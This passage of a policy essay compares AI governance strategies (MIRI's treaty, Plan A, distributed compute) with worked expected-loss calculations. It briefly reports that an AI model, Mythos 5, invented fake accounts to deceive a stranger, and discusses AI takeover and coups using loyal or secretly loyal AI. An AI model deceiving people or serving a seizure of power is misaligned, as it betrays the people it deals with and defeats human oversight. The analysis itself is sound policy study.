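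When Buterin broke with FLI, Bitcoinist reported that he feared solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile". The two faults can reinforce each other, because officials whose controls are failing are likely to ask for stronger ones. This could plausibly happen with home computers. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If better algorithms tripled the effectiveness of each operation every year for five years, a 243-fold gain, 0.02–0.04% of those devices could train a model equal to today's best. If governments halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would take 0.3–0.6%.

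If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would cap it with tradable permits or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Nobody would lose an existing laptop, but some of his readers object strongly to chips that limit what owners can do with their machines. The effect on civil liberties therefore depends on how long governments need the limits and how fast algorithms improve. Someone who expects to need a ban for five years can reasonably think of it as regulation of a few large companies, but anyone who expects to need it for 50 has to consider what officials would do about computers in people's homes.

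### The objections to Plan A and the replies

1a3orn likes Plan A's public research but objects that the plan would make nearly all AI use visible to governments. Inspectors would tap the data centres' optical cables, and there would be no new open-weight models for people to run privately. Plan A does promise that some providers will keep no record of what users type, but it would cap the compute covered by the full promise at about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion would have no such protection. If the world used all three allowances, the full promise would cover one millionth of the compute, and only fairly weak AIs. Private chats may not need much compute, but a business or political campaign that depended on strong AI would have to use machines that governments could watch.

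Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse without Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of how governments used it. He conceded that one could plausibly argue a full shutdown is less frightening in this respect. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of AI use were private. This is a useful concession, but it doesn't answer 1a3orn's other complaint, that nothing forces governments to keep the privacy promise. Plan A includes elaborate threats to stop countries from secretly building superintelligence, but nothing comparable to stop them from secretly reading their citizens' messages.

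*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) quotes a broader objection from Krier, who works at an AI company and once worked for the British government. He argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that Plan A would give states the tools of repression. He says its inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. He also objects to a "cadre of elites" deciding which research to permit, and would prefer societies to learn by trial and error, with special precautions for a few risks such as engineered diseases.

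The AI Futures Project answers that Plan A has no world authority. National regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research, private companies would work on alignment in different ways, and the evidence behind each ban would be public. More companies in more countries would have leading models. The American president can already block a model with export controls or take over much of a company's work under emergency laws, often without the public learning why. A ten-year delay would also leave much more time for trial and error than a race would.

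The reply on central planning is mostly convincing. Plan A would use markets for some of its limits, such as tradable permits, and would not nationalise the companies. But the American and Chinese governments would still jointly set a worldwide ceiling on AI, so Krier is right that a few officials would make decisions that affect everyone. One of Plan A's authors acknowledged in the discussion that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects their involvement to go badly.

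The answer on state abuse is much weaker. The powers a president already has are a poor reason to add more. American officials now usually have to demand records from a company, which can object. A tap could let them skip that step. Publishing the regulators' evidence would help in a country where voters, judges or journalists can act on it. Friedman points out that in the United States, Congress controls spending and courts hear claims about property and rights, which would make Plan A harder to adopt but also harder to abuse. He adds that Plan A ignores the possibility that AI will concentrate power further in China's party-state. The AI Futures Project's reply to Krier has no real solution to this.

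Public research would probably do most to prevent coups by companies, because it would make secret loyalties harder to hide. But *Total research transparency would be nice* calls such openness "a very tall order". It would also be incomplete, since companies under Plan A would publish nearly all their code but only some of their training data, and people would have to rely on AI to audit the rest. Another participant in the discussion would rather inspect the finished weights, because researchers have more tools for that. When someone doubted that companies and states would accept full openness, a Plan A author replied that the plan could work with less. Settling for less makes the plan easier to adopt, but it weakens one of the main replies to Krier, because the public would see less of what the companies and regulators were doing.

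A commenter on 1a3orn's post raised what may be the hardest problem. For any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that leaves more of it with the people in charge, who have every reason to prefer the second plan. Alexander shares part of this worry, noting that a government could adopt the ban on open weights and quietly drop the requirement to publish research. Kokotajlo answers that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator. He is probably right, but his answer still depends on the signing governments keeping the parts of the deal that limit their own power.

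### Who would own the chips

Open weights would avoid the need to trust those governments, but the benefit depends heavily on who owns compute. The number of AI workers an owner can run is roughly

$$N = \frac{C}{b},$$

where $C$ is the owner's operations per second and $b$ is the number that each worker needs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have about $10^{23}$ operations per second by 2030. If an AI worker needed as much computation as a human brain, for which estimates run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, the company could run between one million and ten billion of them.

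At $10^{15}$, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the company has 100 million workers. A person with a single H100, used at the same efficiency, has about one, and a hospital with 16 of the chips has about 13, even if all three have downloaded the same model. Extra compute can also improve the answers. OpenAI's o1 model improved from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it could use more computation per problem. Publishing a model would give everyone the same knowledge, but the company could still do millions of times as much work as the person or the hospital.

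The supply of open models is also fragile. Alexander notes that the most recent ones cost over $100 million to train, that most are Chinese, and that the Chinese government is growing more sceptical of giving them away. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies may want to publish one. Matching an old model quickly becomes cheaper while building the best one becomes more expensive, so an open-weight strategy could keep giving the public models that are good but always worse than the best.

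Plan A tries to spread compute. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. This would be an improvement on a race that one company wins, but a user might not be able to choose among all ten, because a government could still restrict what its own citizens use. Alexander points out that foreign companies usually comply when the United States tells them to block American customers.

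Davidson and colleagues would share AI according to what it can do. Most abilities could go to everyone. Strong hacking abilities would go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee military AI without releasing it. Employees and outside auditors would have access to AI research systems to look for secret loyalties. Armies would buy from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. If a president's AI looked for loopholes in the constitution, a court and an opposition party with equally good AI could find the same loopholes and contest them. This arrangement would probably protect people better than giving every citizen a much weaker system, but it is less decentralised than many supporters of open weights want, because someone has to decide which institutions to trust.

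### Monitoring, burdens and ways back

| Approach | What governments would monitor | Who would bear most of the burden | How easily people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained development | Little by law beyond chip sales, though companies check some users' chats | Everyone outside the leading companies and governments | Easily at first, but perhaps never after an AI-enabled coup |
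| MIRI's treaty | Chips, factories, data centres, AI researchers and probably some uses of existing models | AI companies, chipmakers and researchers | A state could leave with 12 months' notice, though officials might keep the registers and their powers |
| Plan A | Chips, factories, data centres and much of what runs in them | The same companies, and most users of strong AI | Governments could change the limits, but nobody could withdraw published methods |
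| Distributed power | Mainly dangerous uses, such as DNA synthesis | Victims of misuse, and people without compute | Governments could change who owns chips, but nobody could recall published weights |

An AI-enabled coup may be the hardest of these outcomes to undo. Dictators die and their supporters desert them, but Davidson and colleagues think a ruler could use loyal AI systems to preserve the regime indefinitely. A treaty's enforcers would have more limited power as long as the ban also bound them, because they could stop other people's projects but would have no AI able to replace soldiers. Under Plan A, the governments regulating expert-level AI could also put it in their armies, so the safeguards against abuse would matter much more.

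MIRI's treaty might only postpone this problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that, once the restrictions end, one globally monitored project should develop superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to fear a single project. No outsider would have equally strong AI to audit it with, and governments and armies would all depend on one supplier. But they acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing and protect its models better against theft. A treaty that ended with several projects under shared inspection would protect better against a coup, but it would bring back some of the competition the ban was meant to stop.

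Someone who believes that a company's internal models will soon give its leaders a decisive advantage has good reason to accept strong enforcement of a treaty, even if they distrust governments. If they came to think that armies and ministries would depend on human staff for decades, they would see the enforcers as the greater danger and would probably prefer to spread chips, audits and defences without a treaty.

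## How values change the choice, with a worked comparison

People can agree on every fact and still choose different strategies. Suppose two voters both think a treaty would halve the chance of human extinction and double the chance of a permanent dictatorship. One might support it and the other oppose it, and no inspection or AI test could show that either was mistaken. They might disagree about how bad tyranny is, how much future people count, how much delay harms people who will die soon, or whether some ways of reducing risk are wrong even if they work.

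### Tyranny compared with extinction

The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century did not last long. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China changed course after Mao, and that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years. He asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck. If such regimes always end, even a dreadful one would ruin only a small part of humanity's future, so extinction would be much worse.

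A ruler with loyal AI systems might keep power indefinitely, and a world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls such a future an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord, and suggests that one that lasted forever could be as bad as extinction or worse.

A weight, *w*, can express how bad a person thinks permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. If *w* is 1, the two are equally bad. If *w* is 0.5, tyranny is half as bad, so the person would accept one extra percentage point of extinction risk to avoid two points of tyranny risk. Someone who thinks life under the regime would be worse than no life at all would set *w* above 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, under the slogan "Better dead than Red". An official with a *w* of 2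 would accept an extra 20% chance of extinction to avoid a 10% chance of permanent rule by a rival.

A high *w* favours whichever strategy is less likely to end in tyranny, which is not necessarily distributed power. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk but think the current race creates more.

Losing control of AI might not kill everyone either, which complicates the comparison. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. He argues that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, while people who seize power are often selfish and may be vengeful or sadistic. But if an AI seized power, part of its training would have failed, and he expects future systems to get much more of their training from tasks that reward success instead of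 kindness. In July 2026, Mythos 5 invented fake accounts to deceive a stranger, which is a reason to give that second point more weight than he did.

### The weight of future people

A supporter of a ban may be thinking mainly of people who don't exist yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support $10^{10}$ people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

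Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of reaching that future would be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year treaty would be worth its delay if it reduced the risk by more than one in 100 million. Small changes in risk would still matter if people never settled other galaxies. In a post on risk, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) supposes only that about 8 billion people live on Earth at any time for another million years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

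This is a strong argument for safety but not automatically for a ban, because Bostrom's "existential risks" include anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become. Permanent tyranny would count, and a permanent ban might too.

Other people think morality is mainly about those who are alive or will exist anyway. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to those people, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Bostrom notes that each living person would then lose about 40 years of life, which puts extinction on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. If some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy the distant future, they would lose far more from extinction, but also far more from being made to wait.

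Most people seem to be somewhere in between. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but allowed recovery. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely extinction from any cause was this century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% among Americans, and 15% and 40% among Chinese respondents.

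These thresholds are not very stable. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about a threat to a city of a million people before asking about extinction, the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet these respondents did not prioritize preventing extinction over healthcare or education any more than a control group did. So a politician seeking public support for a treaty should probably not rely on arguments about trillions of future lives.

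### What delay costs the living

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive now if a superintelligence could cure ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

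$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

so *x* can be as high as 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

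$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after it (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies it to several cases.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
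| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the danger is extreme. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could support a treaty lasting decades if they shared MIRI's pessimism. But following the formula can also mean taking risks that many people would find shocking. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone.

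Bostrom adds that someone who values a year of life less the further away it is should usually wait longer, unless AI would also make life much better, in which case impatience favours launching sooner. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens the delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest once engineers have the finished system to study, so he advises moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. MIRI's treaty would stop development much earlier. Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts is closer to his recommendation.

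The death rate Bostrom assumes overstates the harm of short delays. He uses a constant 2.5% a year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years, but his own figure for daily deaths implies that only about 0.8% of the world's people die each year now. A realistic rate, low at first and rising as people age, would lengthen many of the waits in the table. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that drug development would still be fairly slow, so the oldest patients might die even if nobody delayed superintelligence. And weaker AI might find some of the cures. Bostrom accepts that this would matter a great deal. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten does now.

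In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and Bostrom's argument is meant to appeal to him more than to most people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that Bostrom had left out outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others said that people want their children to live and humanity to continue, and that years of life don't measure this. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view and would not endorse it all things considered. In his introduction to the paper's online version, he also says he had planned to analyse the case for future generations but set it aside for length.

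### Liberty and consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and an operation that goes wrong kills only the patient. Someone with terminal cancer may reasonably want to gamble on superintelligence, but they would also be gambling with everyone else's life. A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, as a way to take a long shot at a longer life without endangering others.

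Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. A developer's willingness to take the risk personally is therefore a poor guide to what others would accept, which is a good argument against letting a company decide for the world.

Consent is also a problem for a ban. Patients who would die during the delay have not agreed to it, and neither have researchers whose work the ban would outlaw. No policy could get everyone's agreement, so supporters of either strategy have to say whose agreement is enough. FLI's Statement requires public buy-in but doesn't specify whose. *Democratising Risk* argues that researchers who study extinction should state their moral assumptions openly and give the public more say in the judgement. That would help, but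 a majority in one country still cannot consent on behalf of people in another.

Some people treat liberty as one good among several and would give up some of it to reduce a large enough risk. Others treat it as a limit, and might hold that no government may search homes for computers without a warrant, or bomb another country's data centre to prevent a disaster that might not happen, whatever the expected benefit. Those limits could rule out a ban that needed such measures, but a right not to have others risk one's life could also rule out building superintelligence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that anyone who wants to prevent mass killing must accept that the power to prevent it exists somewhere, in one place or in many.

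### Two people compare the strategies

A simple calculation can show how these values combine with beliefs about facts. All the numbers are illustrative. Let

$$L = E + wT,$$

where *L* is the expected loss, *E* is the chance of extinction and *T* is the chance of permanent tyranny. Extinction counts as a loss of 1, and *w* is 0.5. Under a ban, the chance of extinction depends on whether the treaty holds:

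$$E = h e_1 + (1-h)e_2.$$

Here *h* is the chance that it holds, $e_1$ the risk of extinction if it does and $e_2$ the risk if it fails.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the treaty holds | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Extinction risk if it holds | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Extinction risk if it fails | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Overall extinction risk under a ban | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Tyranny risk under a ban | 0.10 | 0.20 |
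| **Loss under a ban** | **0.40** | **0.17** |
| Extinction risk under distributed power | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Tyranny risk under distributed power | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Loss under distributed power** | **0.625** | **0.075** |

Person 1 thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so they support the ban. Person 2 thinks extinction is unlikely and that the treaty would probably collapse, leaving the world in slightly more danger than before, so they support distributed power. Both views are realistic. The AI Futures Project gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of lasting ten years, and Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%.

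Now suppose they exchange some of their beliefs and keep the rest.

| Beliefs exchanged | Person 1: ban | Person 1: distributed | Person 2: ban | Person 2: distributed | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All extinction risks | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.625 | Both |
| Chance that the treaty holds | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.155 | 0.075 | Neither |
| Tyranny risk under a ban | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.12 | 0.075 | Neither |
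| The last two together | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.105 | 0.075 | Neither |

The danger of extinction is a crux for this pair, unlike the strength of the treaty or the danger from its enforcers, partly because their estimates of extinction under distributed power differ by a factor of twelve, much more than their other estimates do. Adopting Person 1's extinction risks would switch Person 2 to the treaty, but only narrowly. Person 2 would return to distributed power if the chance of the treaty holding fell from 20% to below 15%.

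Person 1 would support the ban even if it had only a 6% chance of holding, because a failed treaty would leave the extinction risk at 60%, the same as under distributed power. If a failed treaty made the race deadlier, as Davidson fears, and raised the extinction risk to 80%, the break-even chance would rise to 32%.

### When values decide

Changing *w* would not easily change either person's choice. The two strategies are equally good when

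$$w = \frac{E_{\text{dist}}-E_{\text{ban}}}{T_{\text{ban}}-T_{\text{dist}}}.$$

For Person 1, the two strategies are equally good when *w* is 5, so tyranny would have to be more than five times as bad as extinction before distributed power looked better. Person 2 thinks the ban increases both dangers, so no positive weight would make the ban attractive. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 1 would still give Person 1 more reason to worry about the ban's enforcers, because the ban would lose its advantage once its tyranny risk reached 0.30 rather than 0.55.

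Values are much more likely to decide the matter for someone with less extreme beliefs. Suppose two friends agree that a ban carries a 10% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of tyranny, and that distributed power carries a 20% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of tyranny. The two strategies are equally bad if tyranny is two thirds as bad as extinction. A friend who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction should therefore support the ban, and one who thinks they are equally bad should oppose it.

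Delay adds another cost, *D*, to the ban. Person 1 would be indifferent if *D* were 0.225, the difference between the two losses. In other words, the delay would have to be as bad as a 22.5% chance of extinction. How long a delay that represents depends on who counts. Suppose Person 1 cares only about people alive today and accepts Bostrom's 1,400 years. Someone who dies waiting then loses nearly as much as someone whom AI kills. The wait happens only if the treaty holds, so roughly

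$$D = hd,$$

where *d* is the share of people alive today who would die during it. With *h* at 0.5, *d* would have to be 45%. At Bostrom's constant death rate that takes about 24 years, and at a realistic one considerably longer. If Person 1 also cared about a billion years of future generations, 24 years would be a negligible cost. A treaty meant to last 80 years, by contrast, would outlast most people alive today, so someone who counts only them would have a strong reason to reject it.

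### What the calculation omits

The most important omission is probably disasters that humanity survives. A plague that killed 80% of people would add nothing to *L*, although widely available AI might make one more likely. If Person 2 gave it a loss of 0.8 and thought distributed power made it 12 percentage points more likely than a ban would, the two strategies would be about equal. Someone who cared mainly about the distant future would give the plague a much smaller loss, because the survivors could rebuild. The calculation also leaves out war between rivals, and a future in which people live comfortably but AI makes all the important decisions.

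This comparison treats the treaty's strength and the danger of tyranny as separate, but stricter enforcement could increase both. To raise the chance that the treaty holds by 10 percentage points, Person 1 would accept up to 10 more points of tyranny risk, while Person 2 would accept only one. They could therefore disagree about how strict a treaty should be even after governments had signed it.

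The comparison treats time only as a cost, but what people do with it matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which existing AI still poses a danger, so the pause reduces total risk only if the safety research done in that time lowers later risk by more than the pause adds. Person 1's 10% risk under a treaty that holds therefore assumes that researchers would use the time well.

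Finally, the two people choose once between two pure strategies, as if they knew their own probabilities exactly. In practice, they could support a plan that combines a treaty with wider ownership of chips, or change course as evidence arrived. Someone very unsure of their probabilities has a reason to prefer reversible steps, such as signing a treaty, to irreversible ones, such as publishing weights. But delay also does irreversible harm, because patients die during it.
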